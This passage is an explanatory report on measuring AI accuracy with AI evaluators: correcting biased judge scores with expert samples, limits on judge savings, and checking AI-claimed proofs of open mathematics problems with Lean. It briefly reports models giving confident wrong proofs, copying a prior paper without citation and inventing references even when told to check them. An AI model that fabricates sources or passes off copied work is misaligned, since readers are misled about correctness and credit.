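Suppose the evaluator passes 73.7% of model B's solutions. In a random sample of 100 of them, the evaluator passes 75 and the experts pass 57. The evaluator's pass rate is 18 points too high in the sample, so we subtract 18 points from 73.7% to get an estimate of 55.7%. This method is right on average over repeated samples, whatever kinds of error the evaluator makes.

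A refined version, known as PPI++, starts from the experts' pass rate and uses the evaluator only to adjust for an unusual sample:

estimate = experts' pass rate + λ × (evaluator's pass rate on the large set − its pass rate in the sample)

In the example, the evaluator marked 75% of the expert-graded sample correct, against 73.7% overall. The sample was slightly too easy by the evaluator's standards, so the experts' 57% should be lowered by λ times the 1.3-point difference. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 leaves out the evaluator's grades. The best value depends on how closely the evaluator's verdicts follow the experts'. Here it is about 0.55, which gives an estimate of 56.3%.

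The table applies each method to the earlier solver with a true accuracy of 60%. The MATH-500 evaluator grades 500 solutions, and both the evaluator and experts grade a random sample of 200 others.

| Method | Average error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's raw score | 16 points too high | 1.9 points |
| Correction with estimated T and F | about 0 | 7.7 points |
| Expert grades alone | 0 | 3.5 points |
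| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | 3.8 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | about 0 | 3.2 points |

With an evaluator this lenient, the original method is slightly worse than ignoring the evaluator, and the refined one is only slightly better. Both are far more precise than the correction formula. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this advantage holds generally when the samples are large and the expert grades come from a random sample of the solutions being measured.

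In Fiedler's mathematics test, PPI++ put Gemma 0.7 points behind Qwen, with an interval from −5.0 to +3.4 that included the true difference of +0.3. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at 14 points, with an interval that started at 9.0, well above the true lead of 4.8. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky sample could partly explain the overestimate.

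PPI++ requires the expert-graded sample to resemble the rest of the solver's work. If the sample has an unusually high share of correct solutions, the PPI++ estimate is biased. The correction formula remains unbiased as long as T and F stay the same, so Lee and colleagues prefer it when the sample differs from the rest. PPI++ also needs new expert grades for every solver. Fiedler shows that reusing one solver's grades for another, and adjusting λ for the solvers' different accuracies, turns PPI++ into the correction formula, with the same risk of exaggerating a false lead.

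### How many expert grades an evaluator can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that, when verdicts are yes or no, no unbiased method can make better use of the evaluator than PPI++ does. They assume that the method uses only the grades themselves, and that experts grade a random sample. Even with unlimited evaluator grades, n expert grades are then worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and ground truth. In terms of the error rates,

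ρ² = p(1 − p)(T − F)² / (q(1 − q))

Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half when the evaluator is right at least half the time but no more often than the solver is. Such an evaluator can therefore at best halve the number of expert grades needed.

For example, suppose a solver gets 900 of 1,000 problems right, and an evaluator grades 90% of the solutions correctly, making 100 mistakes. In a favourable case, it catches all 100 wrong solutions but also rejects 100 correct ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 100 expert grades combined with the evaluator's grades estimate the solver's accuracy as precisely as 180 expert grades alone. An evaluator that accepted every solution would also be right 90% of the time, but it would save no expert grades.

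The next table uses error rates given earlier to show what 100 expert grades would be worth when combined with unlimited evaluator grades. The study of olympiad proofs gave only the average of the two error rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the table treats the two rates as equal.

| Evaluator | T | F | Solver 60% correct | Solver 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random one of eight models, MATH-500 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 131 | 120 |
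| GPT-5.5, VerifierBench | 78.9% | 26.7% | 137 | 114 |
| The earlier worked example | 90% | 20% | 200 | 145 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, olympiad proofs | 87.7% | 12.3% | 226 | 147 |
| An invented, more accurate evaluator | 95% | 5% | 509 | 253 |

The same evaluator saves fewer expert grades as the solver improves. With the 90% solver, the first four evaluators are wrong more often than the solver, so by the theorem none of them can double the value of the expert grades. Under a more general version of the theorem, an evaluator that makes ε times as many mistakes as the solver (where ε is at most 1) can multiply the value of expert grades by at most 2/ε. The last evaluator makes half as many mistakes as the 90% solver, so its limit is 4. To multiply the value by ten, an evaluator would have to be wrong no more than a fifth as often as the solver.

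Real savings were often much smaller than the limit. When Dorner, Nastl and Hardt used leading 2024 models to mark multiple-choice answers, the savings stayed below a factor of two except when those models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The savings were below a factor of two even in some cases where the evaluator was better than the solver and the theorem didn't apply.

The theorem compares the evaluator's accuracy at judging with the solver's accuracy at solving. If checking is much easier than solving, an evaluator can be more accurate than even the best solver, and the limit of two no longer holds. The evidence that this is true of proofs is mixed, as the results for GPT-5.5 on exam problems showed. Larger savings are also possible for weak solvers, which a developer may well want to measure because they are cheap to run.

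Experts could also grade selected solutions instead of a random sample, for instance a fixed number from each level of difficulty. The limit on unbiased methods still holds within each level, and in the experiments the evaluator rarely more than doubled the value of expert grades there either. A developer who reuses T and F from other solvers can save more expert grading, but the estimate may be biased, and the theorem covers only unbiased methods.

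Another way around the limit is to use information about the individual questions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, show the solver two answers written by another model and ask which is better. Its choices help predict whether it will get that question right, and so whether a small test set happens to be unusually easy or hard for it. With 50 science questions, the average error over ten models, calculated from the published results, fell from 5.2 points to 2.3. However, each model was tested on only one set of 50 questions, so chance could have affected the results considerably. The method also still needs an answer key for those questions.

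### Reporting an evaluator-based score

Official guidance now calls for developers to test their evaluators, but not to report enough information to correct a score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, recommends that developers name the evaluator, describe any changes made to it, and state whether they checked it against people, against another model or not at all. If they checked it, they should also report the level of agreement. An agreement rate alone doesn't show the size or direction of the bias, so readers also need T and F.

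*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample and testing the evaluator for bias. The network consists of nine countries and the European Union. The document builds on a draft by the US standards institute NIST, which was open for comment until March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

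The network also advises using the same evaluator and marking scheme for every model, so that differences in scores reflect the outputs and not how they were judged. This is sensible but not enough, because the same evaluator graded Fiedler's two models with the same instructions and still treated them differently enough to reverse their order in biology.

Fiedler's own checklist is more demanding. A report should state whether and how the scores are corrected, and give T, F and T − F with confidence intervals. A report that compares models should also give the difference in T − F between them. If T − F is low or differs a lot between models, the authors should make a weaker claim instead of searching for the correction with the best result. Even a small difference does not make a comparison safe. In mathematics, the confidence interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction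 still produced a false lead.

### Estimating accuracy with no expert grades

When no expert has graded any solutions, the disagreement between two evaluators gives a minimum for their average error rate without further assumptions. If they disagree on 18% of solutions, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 9%. Their agreement on the rest doesn't give a maximum, because both could be wrong about those solutions.

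A user who assumes limits on T and F can also bound the solver's accuracy. Suppose an evaluator passes 70% of solutions, T is at least 85% and F is at most 30%. The correction formula then puts true accuracy between 57% and 82%, before accounting for sampling error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a statistical method for estimating accuracy under constraints on an evaluator's error rates.

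Three or more evaluators allow an exact estimate under a much stronger assumption, that their errors are independent once the truth is known. In the simplest case, each evaluator is equally accurate on correct and wrong solutions. If evaluators i and j are right with probabilities aᵢ and aⱼ, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × agreement − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

Three evaluators form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 82% of solutions, both sides of each equation equal 0.64, so 2a − 1 is 0.8 and each evaluator is right 90% of the time. If each evaluator also passes 58% of the solutions, the correction formula gives the model a true accuracy of (0.58 − 0.1)/0.8 = 60%. The equations also hold if every evaluator is right only 10% of the time, so the user must assume that the evaluators do better than chance.

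The general method dates from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene and allows each evaluator its own T and F. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes it as estimating the hidden truth and each evaluator's error rates together. A computer can start by treating the majority verdict as the truth, estimate each evaluator's T and F from that, use those rates to revise the probability that each solution is correct, and repeat the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

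With three evaluators, there are seven unknowns, which are p and each evaluator's T and F. The three verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. Estimating the unknowns uses all seven, so the data can't also test whether the evaluators' errors are independent.

If the evaluators' errors are not independent, the estimated accuracy can be far too high. Suppose all three evaluators grade the same 20% of solutions wrongly, and each is independently right 87% of the time on the rest. Every pair still agrees on about 82% of solutions, so the simple calculation again gives an accuracy of 90%, although the true figure is about 70%.

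Language models fit the assumption of independent errors poorly because they make many of the same errors. Iyengar found that at least six of the eight MATH-500 evaluators accepted the same wrong answer a third of the time. If the evaluators had erred independently, this would have happened about 15% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method would tend to count such answers as correct and so overstate the solver's accuracy.

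Newer methods, such as the one in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), also try to estimate the dependence among evaluators. The CARE method models both bias and correlation without expert grades, according to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026). Instead of assuming independence, these methods assume a particular form of dependence, and they still can't distinguish an error that all the evaluators share from a correct verdict on which they agree.

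A direct test for dependence requires known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses 1,000 labelled items to simulate how accurate a panel's majority vote would be if its members voted independently, allowing for each item's difficulty. It then compares that figure with the panel's real accuracy. A developer with labels for this test could also use them to measure the evaluators' errors. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* found that a small set of labels was usually more useful for calibrating the whole panel than for selecting its most accurate members.

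## Checking claimed solutions to open problems

Open problems have no answer key, and most attempts to solve them fail. Suppose a solver writes 1,000 solutions and 5% are correct. An evaluator with a true positive rate of T = 0.9 and a false positive rate of F = 0.1 accepts 45 of the 50 correct solutions and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Of the 140 accepted solutions, 45 (32%) are correct.

For a precision of 90%, the evaluator could let through only 5 wrong solutions alongside the 45 correct ones. That is 5 out of 950, or an F of about 0.5%. With T fixed at 0.9, the requirement gets stricter as the base rate falls:

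| Base rate | Precision when F is 10% | F needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |

Measured error rates are much higher. GPT-5.5 accepted 26.7% of the wrong proofs on VerifierBench, which were unusually hard to judge. At a base rate of 5%, that would give a precision of about 13%. On olympiad proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average error rate of 12.3%, which would give a precision of about 27% at the same base rate if it accepted wrong proofs and rejected correct ones at equal rates.

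Repeated checks can lower F, but not below the share of wrong solutions that the evaluator accepts on every reading. If that share is 1%, precision can't rise above 84%, even if the evaluator accepts every correct solution. To show with 95% confidence that F is at most 0.5%, we would need the evaluator to reject all of about 600 wrong solutions, and those solutions would have to resemble the ones it will judge later.

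An evaluator with a precision of 32% can still save experts a lot of work. If 50 of 1,000 solutions are correct and the evaluator accepts 140, including 45 of the correct ones, experts could read only those 140. They would read about three solutions for each correct one they find, instead of 20.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's system Aletheia, built on the model Gemini Deep Think, writes proofs in ordinary language, checks them and revises them. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia's evaluator filtered the solutions, and human experts then graded those that passed.

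| Stage | Problems | Share of gradable solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 | |
| Passed by the evaluator | 212 | |
| Clear enough for experts to grade | 200 | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct for the problem as intended | 13 | 6.5% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 2.5% |

The precision of 31.5% is almost the same as in the invented example, but Aletheia's error rates were probably different. If T was 0.9, the 63 correct solutions that passed imply about 70 correct ones among the 700, a base rate of 10%. In that case, the evaluator passed 137 of the 630 incorrect ones, so F was about 22%. Any value of T from 0.5 to 1 gives an F between 22% and 24%.

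This estimate of F applies to the whole process. Aletheia can revise a solution after rejecting it, and each new draft gives a wrong argument another chance to pass, so F for a single reading may be lower. Gemini Deep Think both wrote and judged the solutions, an arrangement that gave the smallest gains in Lu and colleagues' comparison of 37 models.

Fifty of the 63 technically correct solutions answered a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended. A small omission in a problem's wording can make it trivial, as in the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. An evaluator that compares a solution with the problem as written would rightly accept a proof of the trivial version. Lowering F would not remove these solutions, because rejecting them requires knowing what Erdős intended.

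The literature already contained solutions to eight of the 13 remaining problems. Feng and colleagues first counted one of these as new, then reclassified it as a rediscovery within a week of posting the paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with four autonomous solutions instead of five. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The experts assessed about 42 solutions for each one that seems to be new.

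### The two rounds of First Proof

First Proof is a test of research-level mathematics whose setters have unpublished proofs of every problem. This makes judging easier than it is for a truly open problem, but specialists still have to read each answer, because a solver may find a different proof.

In the first round, in February 2026, 11 mathematicians posted ten lemmas, which are minor theorems used to prove larger ones, and also tested language models on them. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed. The models' confidence therefore did not indicate which proofs were correct.

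Anyone could enter the first round, but the organizers did not officially grade outside entries and couldn't check how much human help each had received. OpenAI entered proofs that its unreleased models had produced with feedback from human mathematicians. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed out possible holes in at least one of the six. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, later expert review found about five of OpenAI's proofs correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's.

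The organizers ran the second round themselves, with ten new problems and no human help for the solvers. Thirty mathematicians vetted the answers. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports the results for the four systems that took part, all of them built on publicly available models:

| Rank | Team | System |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ETH Zurich | ChatGPT, with three companies' chatbots checking and improving its answers |
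| 2 | UCLA | ChatGPT with added checking |
| 3 | OpenAI | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone |
| 4 | Princeton | Mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro, with added checking |

The ETH system solved six of the ten problems, and three of the other four were not solved by any system. Both systems that added checks to ChatGPT beat ChatGPT alone, which suggests that the evaluators helped. But ten problems is thin evidence, and the teams' systems differed in other ways. The scores also combine the work of solver and evaluator, so they don't show how many wrong answers the ETH panel approved.

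The mathematicians also noticed copying that an evaluator looking only for errors would miss. Several systems solved the second problem by adapting a human proof from an earlier paper. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, said that some solutions copied phrases and notation from that paper line by line without citing it. The models also invented references, even when told to check them.

Such judging takes a lot of expert time. In the second round, 30 mathematicians vetted at most 40 answers, ten from each of four systems. At the same ratio, a release of 722 papers would need more than 500 mathematicians.

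### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published manuscripts on 372 problems, all written by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. When papers build on each other, one false acceptance can undermine several results. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena.

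By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. Including the withdrawals, there were 17 known faults in four days. This total is weak evidence of how many errors remain, because few specialists could have read many of the papers by then.

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes about half of the manuscripts as unverified at release. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised more formal proofs, set out a procedure for revising papers, and said it had consulted an independent group of mathematicians on how to release results. The announcement mentions no expert review of the papers without Lean code. Readers of those papers had to rely on the prose and on whatever checks OpenAI had made internally.

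The error rate still can't be as high as Aletheia's if the formal proofs do establish the claimed results. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. If that share holds for the 372 problems, about 216 lack one. Even if all 216 solutions were wrong, OpenAI would have released wrong solutions to under 6% of the roughly 3,800 problems the model had failed to solve. The comparable figure for Aletheia was about 22%.

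That comparison is more informative about OpenAI's process than about any single paper. In the same worst case, more than half of the release would be wrong. A reader who wants to use a result without a formal proof still needs to check it.

### Formal proofs written by AI

A formal proof largely removes the problem of the low base rate. Lean's kernel almost never accepts an invalid proof, so F is close to zero for the formal statement, and precision stays near 100% even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. T may be low, because a correct argument can be hard to translate into Lean. A low T means that the solver needs more attempts, but it doesn't limit precision. Barkallah and colleagues' modular method, which uses Lean's structure but keeps the proof in prose, doesn't have this advantage, because a language model still checks whether each step is valid.

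Until recently, language models weren't good enough at Lean for this to be practical. In *FormalProofBench*, Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 200 problems from graduate courses and qualifying exams, each with its formal statement. Models could search Mathlib, run code and revise their work over up to 40 turns. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, proved 33.5% of the problems, and the second best proved 18.5%.

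On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with formal proofs in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes how the formal proofs change what a reader has to check. The papers total 249 pages, but an accompanying file lists twelve main results and shows where to find each formal statement and which axioms its proof uses. To check that the formal proofs establish what the papers claim, a reader needs to study those twelve statements.

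Mathematicians can also use the method on their own work. Taylor has published instructions for verifying a paper, which he says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow.

Before relying on AI-written Lean code, a reader has to rule out added axioms and code that interferes with the checking process. Ravi and colleagues rejected added axioms automatically. The kernel can also have faults, and Lean's developers published an account of one in August 2026. Rechecking a proof with a second, independently written kernel reduces this risk, and OpenAI's August release supports such a check.

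Some formal proofs are too large for most people to check on their own computers. In 2026 Anthropic's AI agents wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. When the mathematician behind Xena tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

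Mistranslated statements, which Lean can't detect, account for a larger share of the accepted proofs when the problems are hard. Suppose a developer translates 100 open problems into Lean and accidentally makes five of them trivial. A solver that can prove 5% of the correctly stated problems will prove about five of those and all five trivial ones. About half of the accepted proofs will then be of the wrong theorem, even though only 5% of the statements were wrong. The same effect could explain why so many of Aletheia's technically correct solutions answered an unintended question.

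Careful review of the statements reduces this risk. For every problem in FormalProofBench, at least one person other than its contributor compared the formal statement with the original. That is feasible for 200 textbook problems. Research problems can require definitions that nobody has yet added to Mathlib, and reviewers then have to check those definitions too.

The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is an extreme case. The company Axiom announced an AI-written formal proof of it in October 2026. The Xena post reports that the file with the formal statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

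He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable if the mistake is a faulty definition that leaves a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and the proof would fail. But if a definition were too broad, the list would include too much and the theorem would be easier to prove, so a successful proof would not expose the mistake.

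A formal statement can also be correct but narrower than the paper's claim. One of OpenAI's October papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality. Its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. Xena calls this an impressive achievement in itself and notes that OpenAI never said the code proved the main theorem.

The same caution applies to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. In six papers from December 2026, OpenAI describes spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere topologically but have a different smooth structure, the structure needed to do calculus on them. One such space would refute the conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a separate build report records that Lean accepted the proof for one. The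 papers also claim that infinitely many exist, which goes beyond what Lean accepted.

Sometimes even the informal problem is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a problem that AI solved in January with a proof in Lean. The posted problem was vague, and mathematicians weren't sure what Erdős had meant. Lean can check a proof for any precise reading, but people have to decide which reading counts as the problem.

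### Whether the result is new or interesting

Formally verifying a proof doesn't establish that the result is new. For problem 728, a contributor searched the literature and found no earlier solution. The same person had often found earlier solutions to other problems that AI was said to have solved, but such a search can't prove that a result is new. Feng and colleagues warn that a model may reproduce an argument from its training text without recognizing it, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

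Credit was already in dispute in August, even though all ten of OpenAI's results had formal proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quotes the mathematician Fournier-Facio, who argued that the company should be held to the same academic standards as other researchers. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

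Proof checkers can't show how important a result is either. Leech and colleagues note that the October release includes apparent solutions to 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but language models chose that list. Leech and colleagues themselves judge at least three of the results to be of the highest theoretical interest.

Even choosing what to formalize requires judgment. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic about using AI to put mathematics into Lean, but fear that rushing to formalize everything could do lasting damage. For example, later proofs will build on the definitions in shared libraries, and if a definition is subtly wrong, Lean will accept valid proofs about the wrong object.
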